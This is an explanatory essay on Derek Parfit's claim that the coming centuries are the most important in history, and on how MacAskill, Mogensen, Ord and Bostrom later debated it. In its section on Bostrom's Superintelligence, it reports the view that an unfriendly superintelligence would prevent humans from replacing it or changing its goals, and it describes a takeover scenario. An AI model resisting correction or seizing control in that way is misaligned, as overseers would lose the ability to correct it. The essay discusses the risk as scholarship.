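# Derek Parfit's claim that the next few centuries matter most, 1984 to 2011, and its later uses

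## The argument in Reasons and Persons (1984)

Derek Parfit (1942–2017) was a British moral philosopher at Oxford. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that the next few centuries would be the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that we live during "the hinge of history". Several writers concerned with human survival have since taken up the claim, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord and the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky. Parfit gave it little direct defence, so later authors have had to look for reasons to support it.

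Parfit began as a historian. Jonathan Dancy, in a memoir for the British Academy, dates his move to philosophy to January 1966, based on a handwritten note on an old typescript. *Reasons and Persons* was his first book. Most of it concerns rationality and personal identity, and its fourth and last part deals with future generations. The book came out during a tense period of the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union together held tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Parfit drew many of his examples from nuclear war and nuclear waste, and when he writes of destroying mankind, he adds "as we now could".

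Two passages in the book bear on the claim. They stand about a hundred pages apart, and Parfit never connects them.

### The sentence on page 351

Part Four opens with a puzzle about the identity of people who do not yet exist. Parfit then says his wider aim is to discuss the part of moral theory that covers our effects on future generations. He calls this the most important part, "since the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". He gives no argument for this claim, before or after making it. The next section is about whether a person conceived at a different time would have been the same person.

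Parfit also does not explain what "important" means here. A century could be important because it holds unusual dangers, or because the people living in it have unusual power over what comes later, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. He comes closest to giving a reason four pages later, when he remarks that science has given our generation great ability to affect future people and to predict those effects. This distinguishes the present from the past, but people in the year 2500 will presumably have more science than we do, so the remark gives no reason to rank our centuries above theirs.

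### Peace, a 99% war and a 100% war

The other passage is section 154, the last before the appendices. Parfit asks the reader to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. These are plainly in order from best to worst, and he asks which of the two steps is larger. He expects most people to choose the step from peace to the 99% war, but he thinks the step between the two wars is "very much greater". Bostrom later used the same comparison in his work on existential risk.

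Counting deaths alone gives the answer Parfit expected from most people, since the 99% war kills ninety-nine people for every one that the 100% war adds. He disagrees because of what could come afterwards. The Earth, he writes, will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. The survivors of a 99% war might rebuild and go on to live through that billion years, whereas a 100% war would end human history. He compares the whole possible history to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. If civilisation is 5,000 years old and the day represents a billion years, about 0.4 seconds have passed. A full second would represent some 11,600 years, so the comparison holds for any ordinary dating of the first civilisations.

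Parfit gives no argument that the surviving 1% of humanity, roughly 50 million people in 1984, could rebuild, but his conclusion does not depend heavily on that assumption. If the chance of recovery were only one in ten, a war that killed 99% of people would still leave, on average, 100 million of the billion years.

Parfit names two groups who ought to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total of happiness minus suffering, would follow the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in calling the destruction of mankind by far the greatest conceivable crime, because it would remove so much possible happiness. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares instead about what Sidgwick called "ideal goods": the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just worldwide community. They would agree about extinction because the highest achievements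 in these areas probably lie in the future. Parfit's main example is his own subject, non-religious ethics. He writes that many people have studied it systematically only since about 1960, which makes it the youngest and least advanced of the sciences and the one with the most room to improve.

This appeal to ideal goods is brief but important to the argument, because Parfit could hardly rest the case against extinction on the utilitarian total alone. Some sixty pages earlier, he had shown that if we judge populations by their total happiness, then for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, because its total would be higher. He named this the Repugnant Conclusion and thought it gave strong grounds for resisting the principle behind it. Believers in ideal goods reach the same judgment about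 extinction without that principle, but they must predict that the best science, art and politics are still to come.

### Why distance in time does not count

A billion years of future matters greatly only if late events matter as much as early ones. Parfit had defended that premise at the start of Part Four with an example in which someone leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, and a hundred years later it wounds a child. The child did not exist when the glass was left there, but Parfit sees no reason why that should make the injury matter less.

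Parfit argued against the social discount rate, the economists' practice of reducing the weight of future benefits and harms by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. He points out that at 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. The figure is actually about 37 billion, or 1.05 to the power of 499. (In an appendix he gives the same billion for 400 years, which is slightly too soon; the ratio passes a billion after about 425.) Such discounting would defeat the argument of section 154. At 5%, a steady yearly benefit that lasts for ever is worth only twenty times its yearly value, so the billion years would count for no more than twenty years do today.

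Parfit considers six arguments for the discount rate, and his usual reply is that each defence relies on something that only roughly correlates with time. For instance, predictions about the far future are more often wrong, but Parfit answers that we should then discount for improbability and give full weight to any harm that does occur. The argument he found hardest to assess concerns investment. Money set aside today grows, so compensating someone for an injury in twenty years costs less now than compensating someone for the same injury next year. Parfit accepts this, but replies that the injury is just as bad, and that the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant if nobody is going to pay it. Future people may also be richer than we are, but that is a reason to give less weight to benefits for rich people, and it does not apply if our successors are poor.

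Some economists worry that without a discount rate, people now would have to make endless sacrifices for the future. Parfit answers that we should limit the sacrifice directly. If preventing a small catastrophe soon and a large one later would require the same sacrifice from us, concern about sacrifice gives no reason to prefer preventing the small one.

### Whether extinction is worse for anyone

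In Parfit's example of broken glass left in a wood, the child exists whether or not anyone leaves the glass there. Extinction is a harder case because most of what Parfit counts as lost consists of lives that would never begin, and no one would exist to miss them. This allows an objection from the person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Jan Narveson gave the view its best-known slogan, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, that we favour making people happy and are neutral about making happy people. On this view, a war that kills everyone is worse than one that kills 99% only because of the harm to the last 1%, so the people whom Parfit expected to disagree with him would be right.

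In 1984 Parfit attacked the view with cases that don't involve extinction. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he had already described a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste. The tank leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. The same people would have lived either way, so the technician harms them in the ordinary sense. In a harder version in *Reasons and Persons*, a community picks a risky energy policy that raises its standard of living over the next century but buries waste where an earthquake will one day release it. Many centuries later, the radiation gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about forty.

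A policy on that scale changes who meets whom and when they have children. A child conceived a month earlier or later is a different child, and the differences spread until, after a few centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. The people the radiation kills have lives worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so the risky policy is not worse for any of them. On the person-affecting view, their deaths therefore cannot count as a bad effect of the policy, and Parfit took this to show that the view is false. He called the puzzle the non-identity problem.

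The argument is powerful, but it does not cover extinction. Parfit proposed replacing the person-affecting view with the principle that, if the same number of people would live in either of two outcomes, the outcome in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. This principle covers the nuclear waste case. Extinction changes the number of people, and for such cases he needed a more general principle, which he called Theory X and admitted he had not found. A critic could therefore accept everything he said about the risky policy and still not be troubled by the prospect of a billion years without people.

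Parfit returned to the subject at the end of his life in a talk at EAGxOxford, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The Effective Altruism Newsletter (2016) announced the conference for 18–20 November 2016 with Parfit among the speakers, and the EA Forum lists the transcript under that year. He also submitted a draft paper on the subject on 1 January 2017 and died early the next morning. The paper was published as Parfit (2017), *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*.

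The talk and the paper open with the same example. People discover how to live for a thousand years, in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have all died. The case is simpler than nuclear war because nobody dies early and everybody gets what they chose. Some pessimists would see nothing bad in this ending because they think most lives contain too much suffering. Parfit replied that this view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering. On the person-affecting view, there is also nothing bad in the ending, because it is worse for no one.

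Parfit's new answer replaces "worse for" with "less good for". In the paper he calls his 1984 appeal to principles that do not mention benefits to particular people "a bad mistake". He argues that coming into existence can be good for someone, even though never existing would not have been bad for them. An outcome is then in one way worse if it benefits people less than the alternative would have, even if the two outcomes benefit different people. Suppose Clare can have a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and have a different child who will live to eighty. Having the first child is not worse for that child, but it is less good for that child than waiting would have been for the other. Ending human history, he said in the talk, would be "very much less good for very many future people".

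He also tried to show that comparisons confined to "worse for" go round in circles. Take these outcomes:

| | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| B | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| C | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

Tom does worse in A than in B, Harry does worse in B than in C, and Dick does worse in C than in A. If we look only at who does worse, A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Yet each outcome contains one life of sixty years and one of eighty, and the three outcomes look equally good. A defender could say that the ranking depends on which outcomes are available, but Parfit thought this impossible, since how good an outcome is cannot depend on what else might have happened.

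The weakest point of the new answer is the step from benefits to duties. Many people accept what Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, calls the Procreation Asymmetry, the view that morality requires us not to create miserable people but does not require us to create happy ones. Parfit argues well that existence can be a benefit. If a wretched life can be bad for the person who lives it, even though never existing would not have been better for that person, then a happy life can be good for the person who lives it. He has less to say to someone who accepts this but insists that a person who never exists has no complaint. He conceded that this thought has moral force, but answered that people with good lives have reason to be grateful for them and that avoiding complaints is only one part of morality. He promised to return to the claim but did not do so in the draft,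 which he marked "unfinished".

### Testing Parfit's guess about most people

Parfit gave no evidence for his guess that most people would find the step from peace to a war that kills 99% of people larger than the step from 99% to 100%. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked members of the British public to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater. In the plain version, 213 of 257 people gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of the 213 (23%) thought the step from 80% to 100% was larger.

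The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. This also lowers the ratio of people killed to survivors from 99:1 to 4:1. Both effects should have made it easier to agree with Parfit, but most people still did not.

Other groups of participants saw altered versions. The table shows what share of the participants with the expected ranking thought the step to 100% was the larger one. The researchers ran the study on 1,251 British participants and repeated it with 855 Americans. They also gave two of the versions to 196 Oxford students and to 71 people who named reducing existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) as their most important cause.

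| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% | | |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% | | |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| People die, but survivors' descendants have a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

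Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. The reminder is the best evidence that people overlook those consequences, because it roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit in both countries without any promise of a happy future. The sterility result is less certain, since the American difference from the plain version fell just short of statistical significance. In the version with the very good future, the researchers also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so concern for Parfit's "ideal goods", as well as for happiness, may partly explain the high figures.

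Parfit was right, then, about what most people say when asked without prompting. Many of them seem not to hold that view very firmly, which gives his own view some support, though a survey cannot settle which step is larger.

The original team ran the American and Oxford repeats, and there seems to be no independent rerun of the three-outcome question. In the closest recent work, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked a simpler question. Between 66% and 70% of their American and Chinese participants said that extinction within a hundred years would be bad, compared with 78% of the Americans whom Schubert and colleagues had asked whether extinction would be bad. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad.

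### From the stakes to the next few centuries

Even if Parfit is right about all of section 154, and losing the future would make extinction far worse than a war that kills 99% of us, the sentence on page 351 does not follow. Someone living half a million years from now, with 99.95% of the billion years still ahead, could make the same comparison and reach the same conclusion. The stakes of extinction stay almost constant for a very long time, so they don't make the next few centuries matter more than later ones. The next few centuries could matter more if extinction were more likely in them than in later ones. But Parfit's phrase "as we now could" only distinguishes his own time from the centuries before nuclear weapons, not from any later century.

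The stakes also depend on the risk of extinction. If that risk stayed at 1% per century forever, humanity would last about 10,000 more years on average, a tiny fraction of the billion. The future can be anywhere near as long as Parfit imagines only if the risk falls a long way and stays low. He gave no reason to expect this in 1984, and first offered one in 2011, in the passage about the hinge of history.

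## The "hinge of history" in On What Matters (2011), and whether the claim is true

Parfit used the phrase "hinge of history" near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters*, which runs to about 1,400 pages and deals mostly with reasons, the main moral theories and whether moral claims can be true. The closing pages ask whether human history has been worth all the suffering in it. Parfit was inclined to think that the past had been worth it, at least in utilitarian terms, because it contained more happiness than suffering. He had little patience with Schopenhauer's complaints that life is worse than nothing and that it is soon over, which he compared to Woody Allen's complaint about a hotel where the food is terrible and the portions are small. Parfit was hopeful but unsure about the future. Andreas Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued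 Human Survival* that Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good.

In the hinge passage, Parfit writes that two centuries of discoveries in science and technology have made the world change faster than ever, and that people will soon be better able to transform "ourselves and our successors" as well as their surroundings. He calls this humanity's "most dangerous and decisive period" and says we will survive it if we act wisely over the next few centuries. Our descendants could then, if necessary, spread through the galaxy. A few pages later he concludes, "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history."

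The first volume had ended with what looks like a different answer. In a sentence that the website Farnam Street quotes, Parfit says what matters is that rich people give up some luxuries, stop overheating the atmosphere and look after the planet in other ways "so that it continues to support intelligent life". The goal in both answers is survival, but the first volume lists specific actions, whereas the hinge passage names no particular danger.

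### What the passage adds

The speed of change has the same weakness as Parfit's 1984 remark about science, since it distinguishes our time only from the past. The power to change our successors is more promising, because a generation that could decide what later people are like would shape them in ways they might never be able to undo. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis imagined an age that throws off the influence of all earlier ages and dominates all later ones. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of several effective altruism organisations, quotes the passage in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019). Lewis placed this age, for illustration, in the hundredth century AD. Parfit says only that we will have such power "soon", and he would need a reason to place it nearly eight thousand years earlier than Lewis did.

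Parfit's most important addition is the idea that the danger can end. The astronomer Carl Sagan had described a similar period in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) and called it the "time of perils". Sagan was writing about planets in general, where a civilisation discovers science and quickly gains the means to destroy itself. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) says he believes that Sagan influenced Parfit. But Sagan's civilisations save themselves by restraint, while Parfit relies on wisdom for the next few centuries and on humanity spreading through space after that.

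### The Oxford Union talk and the third volume

In a talk at the Oxford Union, Parfit explained why distance would help. Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to charity, organised the event. MacAskill dates the talk to June 2015. EA Forum's *Hinge of history* dates it to 10 October, but the Oxford Union (2015) uploaded the video that day, so this may be only the upload date.

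Parfit now thought it fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. If so, he said, the present may be the critical period for the whole universe, because only we could give rise to a galaxy-wide civilisation that lasts for billions of years. This would make extinction worse, but again in later centuries as well as our own.

Parfit argued that human history might end soon in many ways. The simplest is a very large asteroid, while nuclear war probably wouldn't end it. Settling other planets would protect us against many of these dangers, so he concluded that the most dangerous time is before we spread out.

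Nuclear war had been his central example in 1984, and the asteroid is a poor replacement. Asteroids threatened people in the Stone Age at least as much as they threaten us, so the argument makes all of history before the first space settlements dangerous and does not single out the present. The risk is also small. MacAskill puts the chance of a collision at about 1 in 100 million a year, or one in a million per century, and says astronomers have already found all the near-Earth asteroids more than ten kilometres across. People who study existential risk tend to worry more about superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in almost every field, and a second planet would give little protection against a hostile one.

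Parfit returned to the subject in the closing pages of the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), published after his death. He writes that what now matters most is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival, some of which we are creating ourselves. He adds that if we survive the next few centuries, our successors could end these risks by spreading through the galaxy. On the same pages he argues that rich people ought to transfer at least a tenth of what they inherit or earn to the poorest, but he calls this "one thing that greatly matters", not what matters most. According to the EA Forum, he intended to write another volume on practical questions, including global poverty and existential risk. He never wrote it, and his argument that humanity would be safer after the next few centuries stayed as brief as it had been in the talk.

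### MacAskill's version of the claim

MacAskill set out his doubts in the 2019 forum post and then in the paper, published in 2022 as a chapter in a book on Parfit's legacy. He found words such as "important" and "critical" too vague to test, so he replaced them with influentialness, the expected good that a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly at a given time instead of investing it.

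He chose this measure because it bears on whether to give money away now or later. A sum that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. Someone who wants to improve the long-run future, and who expects humanity to last for millions of years, loses very little of that future by waiting two centuries. If the extra money did good in proportion to its amount, a pound spent today would have to do 17,000 times as much good as a pound spent then to match waiting. Only a very unusual opportunity, such as living at the hinge of history, could justify spending now.

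Influentialness depends on what people know as well as on what is happening around them. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape humanity's whole future but could not have known it. That person lived at a pivotal time without being influential. By the same reasoning, a century could be the most dangerous in history and still not be the most influential, if nobody living in it understood the danger well enough to reduce it.

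MacAskill tests the claim that people alive today are among the most influential of the astronomically many people who will ever live. He acknowledges that this is stronger than what Parfit said about the next few centuries. A donor needs the stronger claim to justify spending now, because if the hinge comes in 2300, the right course today is to save. So MacAskill could be right about people alive today and Parfit could still be right about the next few centuries.

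### How unlikely is it to begin with?

MacAskill first asks how probable the claim is before we look at any evidence. He assumes that each of us should reason as if we were chosen at random from everyone who ever lives, a principle that Bostrom called the self-sampling assumption. On this principle, the chance that a given Scot is among the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance that you are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. The future population could be much larger than that. One billion people per century, for the billion years that the Earth may stay habitable, would make 10,000 trillion.

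Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, or prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by the Bayes factor, how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual 5% significance level gives a factor of around 3, and that a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The case for a time of perils rests on informal arguments about events that have not happened yet, and he sees no reason to give those arguments three million times the weight of a trial.

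MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". If a pack of cards comes out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled it, even though a shuffle is just as likely to produce that order as any other. He thinks we should be similarly suspicious of our own reasoning if we conclude that we live at the most influential time of all. People have thought so before. In ancient China, Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to unify the country, calling this "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

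In the 2019 post, MacAskill started with a prior of about 1 in 100,000 that ours is the most influential century and ended up with a probability between 0.1% and 1%. He called this range very made-up and very unstable. It is still 100 to 1,000 times his prior, and he thought that even a probability of 0.1% might justify putting significant resources into what would be best if the claim were true.

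Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill is discussing a different claim from Parfit's. MacAskill's version includes an astronomical number of future people, so if we knew it to be true, we would know that humanity survives, and preventing extinction would not be urgent. For Parfit, the hinge was a time when survival was in doubt. Mogensen suggests replacing the actual number of future people with the expected number, which can be enormous even if extinction is quite likely.

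This change greatly raises the prior. Under the self-sampling assumption, the prior is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, where N is the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. Short futures dominate this average, which makes it larger than one divided by the expected value of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, the prior is at least a tenth of 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. The Bayes factor needed to reach a probability of 1 in 10 then falls from about 10 million to about 8,500.

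MacAskill had already partly answered this objection. He thinks Parfit would accept that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential people ever. That claim takes a long future as given, so the tiny prior applies to it in full. Mogensen's figure of 1 in 77,000 does little to support the claim, because almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that we are the last generation.

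In a comment on the 2019 post, Ord rejects the prior itself. Extinction and value lock-in, after which one set of values controls the future indefinitely, can each happen only once. If such an event has some constant chance of happening in each century, the first one is more likely to come early than late, so Ord thinks the prior should shrink as we look further ahead. He quantifies this with Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in n periods, and we know nothing else about its chances, the rule gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that it happens in the next period.

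*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, which gives the coming one roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the hinge of history. Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. He estimates that about a twentieth of all people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the figure to 5%, or 2.5% on a variant of the rule that he favours. Ordinary evidence could then lift the probability above 10%.

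MacAskill replies that Ord is estimating the chance of a lock-in or extinction event this century, not the chance that we are the most influential people. He also argues that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. In a world of only three people, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, although one of them must be. The result also depends heavily on whether we start counting from the origin of our species, the industrial revolution or the first mammals.

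Ord replied that he would use the rule where an event at one time rules out the same event later, but not for strength or beauty when the total population is known. He added that MacAskill's approach proves too much, because a tiny prior for the hinge implies almost no chance of extinction soon. If humanity ended in the next century, it would be no surprise if this century or the next turned out to be the most influential. In a footnote to the 2022 chapter, MacAskill dismissed Ord's proposal as a red herring.

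Ord seems right that extinction differs from strength, and MacAskill had agreed in the comments that early people may be more likely to be influential. But Ord's figure rises a hundredfold when he counts lives instead of centuries, so it also deserves little confidence. With priors this unstable, neither side can settle the matter without looking at the evidence.

### Growing knowledge and two unusual facts

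In his other argument, which does not need a prior, MacAskill compares us with a well-educated European in 1600, who believed that witches could summon storms and that mice grew spontaneously in piles of straw. This person knew nothing of the risks from asteroids or supervolcanoes, could have done nothing about them, and held moral views about women, slavery and torture that we now reject. We would rather this person had left money to us than tried to improve the distant future directly. MacAskill thinks the same is true, less clearly, of someone in 1970, when nobody had yet developed the idea of nuclear winter. If influentialness has grown with knowledge, and knowledge keeps growing, people in the future will be more influential than we are.

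He uses one of Parfit's hopes to argue against the hinge claim. If non-religious ethics makes the progress that Parfit hoped for in 1984, our successors will know much better than we do what is worth doing with their resources.

Mogensen doubts that this argument shows we should save. If direct spending and investing had both become more effective at the same rate over the centuries, the improvement in spending would give us no reason to prefer investing today. To support saving, MacAskill would have to compare the two at each point in history, but he looks only at spending.

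The line between spending and investing is also unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to treat an attempt in 1600 to change religious values as direct spending. A natural definition would count anything done to benefit the distant future as investment. But then longtermists, who see improving the long-run future as a key moral priority, would be investing whatever they did, and they would no longer have to choose between giving now and investing to give later.

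MacAskill grants that the present is unusual in ways that favour the hinge claim. Because humanity still lives on one planet, any given sum is a larger share of the world's resources than it would be in a civilisation spread across many stars. One person can also reach almost anyone else at once, whereas a message to even the nearest other star would take more than four years. MacAskill thinks this should raise our estimate of the claim's likelihood a good deal, although he adds that we may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

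MacAskill regards fast growth as the strongest argument on Parfit's side. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, and this cannot last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would produce 10 billion billion times today's total output for every atom in the galaxy. If the future depends on how people handle a few crucial technologies, they are most likely to encounter them while technology is advancing quickly. But MacAskill objects that this does not favour our own lifetimes over some later century in the next few thousand years. His objection weakens his bolder claim much more than it weakens Parfit's, and he accepts that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years.

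### MacAskill's later view

MacAskill has since moved closer to Parfit's view. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded, he said he had "really changed" his view of how soon advanced AI might arrive. He now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He took the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities rise very fast and technological change soon follows, even more seriously. According to the summary published with the interview, he had previously been sceptical about the hinge of history and now believes that humanity is entering one of its most critical periods ever.

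MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argued in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* that by speeding up research, AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They expect the resulting challenges to include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies, and they want people to start preparing now. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists papers of his from 2026 on preparing for advanced AI and on the character of AI systems.

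MacAskill does not seem to have published a detailed revision of the 2022 chapter, but the change affects its arguments unevenly. If the crucial technology is only years away, his reservation about fast growth is much weaker, because our lifetimes would stand out from later centuries. The case for saving also weakens, since a sum that earns 5% a year grows only 1.6-fold in ten years. Under the base-rate argument, however, anyone who starts at 1 in 100 million would still need a Bayes factor of 10 million. To give the hinge claim a substantial probability now, he must either treat the evidence about AI as far stronger than he thought in 2022 such evidence could be, or give up that prior.

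## How Bostrom and Ord built a case for reducing existential risk

Nick Bostrom, who later directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, gave reasons to expect a high risk of extinction soon and a low risk afterwards. He came to the subject through future technology rather than through Parfit, and his first two papers on it do not cite Parfit.

### From extinction to lost potential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Parfit had compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and the important difference was whether anyone survived. Bostrom's definition also covers catastrophes that billions of people survive, such as a world dictatorship that permanently halts progress.

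Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups, with names from T. S. Eliot and the title of a book on general relativity. A bang is a sudden extinction. In a crunch, humanity lives on but never develops much further. In a shriek, advanced successors realise only a narrow part of what would have been desirable, perhaps because a badly designed superintelligence has taken over. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly loses the things we value.

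The wider definition makes it harder to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. Anyone can agree on whether humanity is extinct, but to say that it has lost its potential, we must first decide what would have been worth achieving. Bostrom counts a permanent halt to technology as a catastrophe in itself. Someone who would be content with a billion years of peaceful farming would disagree, and better estimates of probability would not settle the disagreement.

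Bostrom wrote that humankind may be approaching "a critical phase in its career". He thought there were probably no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century apart from comets and asteroids. The earliest man-made one was the first atomic bomb test, because some of those involved feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Among possible bangs he ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology highest, with self-replicating robots the size of bacteria eating the biosphere. Nuclear war came second, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone switches it off came third, and badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. He called it "misguided" to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but he gave no time frame, so readers can infer little from the figure about the risk in any particular century.

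### Counting the lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

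Bostrom concluded from this that a utilitarian should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay in settling space would lose only a small share of the total possible value. Lowering the risk of never settling space by one percentage point would add 1% of that total in expectation. Since 1% of a billion years is ten million years, a utilitarian should accept a delay of that length in exchange for the one-point reduction in risk.

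Bostrom also considered what a person-affecting view would imply. If nobody now alive will benefit from settling space, extinction would take about forty years of life from each of six billion people, making it comparable in scale to world poverty and disease. If there is even a 1% chance that some of them will live long enough to benefit, the stakes for existing people may be enormous. Settling space quickly would then matter as well as surviving to do it, since people who die of old age in the meantime would not benefit.

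In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom quotes Parfit's comparison of peace and the two nuclear wars at length to explain why existential catastrophes are worse than any disaster in recorded history. He does not quote Parfit's sentence about the next few centuries. Parfit had appealed to Sidgwick's ideal goods, but Bostrom cites the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the human future as a shared project to which we owe some loyalty.

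He then uses Parfit's billion years to calculate the number of future lives. A billion people per century for 10⁷ centuries gives 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10¹⁶ lives on Earth alone.

A millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so reducing the risk by that much saves 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives in expectation. An effort with so small a chance of preventing an existential catastrophe would therefore be worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

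Bostrom goes further by assuming a 1% chance of a future with 10⁵² lives. Cutting risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then, he writes, be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His figures give 10³⁰, so he understates the value by a factor of ten billion, though this makes no difference to his conclusion. He admits in a note that theories that add up value in this way have unsolved problems with extremely small probabilities.

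Bostrom concludes from these calculations that anyone acting for humanity as a whole should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. He first proposed this rule in 2002 and named it "maxipok".

The calculation of 10⁸ lives counts the entire billion years as gained whenever we avoid a catastrophe now, so, like Parfit's argument, it works only if the risk falls and stays low. Bostrom gives reasons to expect this in another part of the paper. He argues that once a civilisation has nearly all the technology it could ever have, few dangerous inventions remain to be discovered, many independent space colonies protect it against local disasters, and superintelligent advisers help it foresee trouble. He compares humanity today to a rocket in mid-air, which cannot stay where it is and must either reach space or crash. This is close to Parfit's idea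 of the hinge of history, and Bostrom gives more reasons for it, but he does not estimate how far the risk would fall.

### One technology, one chance

The argument in Bostrom (2014), *Superintelligence*, depends mostly on a single invention. The book describes controlling a superintelligence as possibly the most important challenge humanity has ever faced, and probably the last. Bostrom thinks we would have only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop us from replacing it or changing its goals. The book's acknowledgements thank both Parfit and Ord for discussions.

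Even if we could control a superintelligence, giving it our present values as its fixed goal could make our moral mistakes permanent. People in medieval Europe thought it respectable to watch a prisoner being tortured to death, and we are probably making serious moral mistakes too. Bostrom would rather have the superintelligence work out what we would want if we knew more and had thought for longer.

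Parfit's version of the hinge idea lacked a definite mechanism. Bostrom's argument about superintelligence supplies one, a single event after which the main decisions cannot be undone. He gave no date for it, but he thought superintelligence "somewhat likely" to arrive this century and said that no part of his argument required a breakthrough to be near.

### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord, a former doctoral student of Parfit's, stated the claim about timing most fully. In *The Precipice* (2020) he dates the dangerous period from the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Since then, he argues, humanity has had the power to destroy itself without the wisdom to be trusted with it. He expects the period to last a few centuries at most, because we will either learn restraint or destroy ourselves.

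Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He returned to four of the risks in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave on 4 February 2024.

| Source of risk | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | His revision in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | not covered |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
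| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| All sources, including unforeseen ones | 1 in 6 | no new figure |

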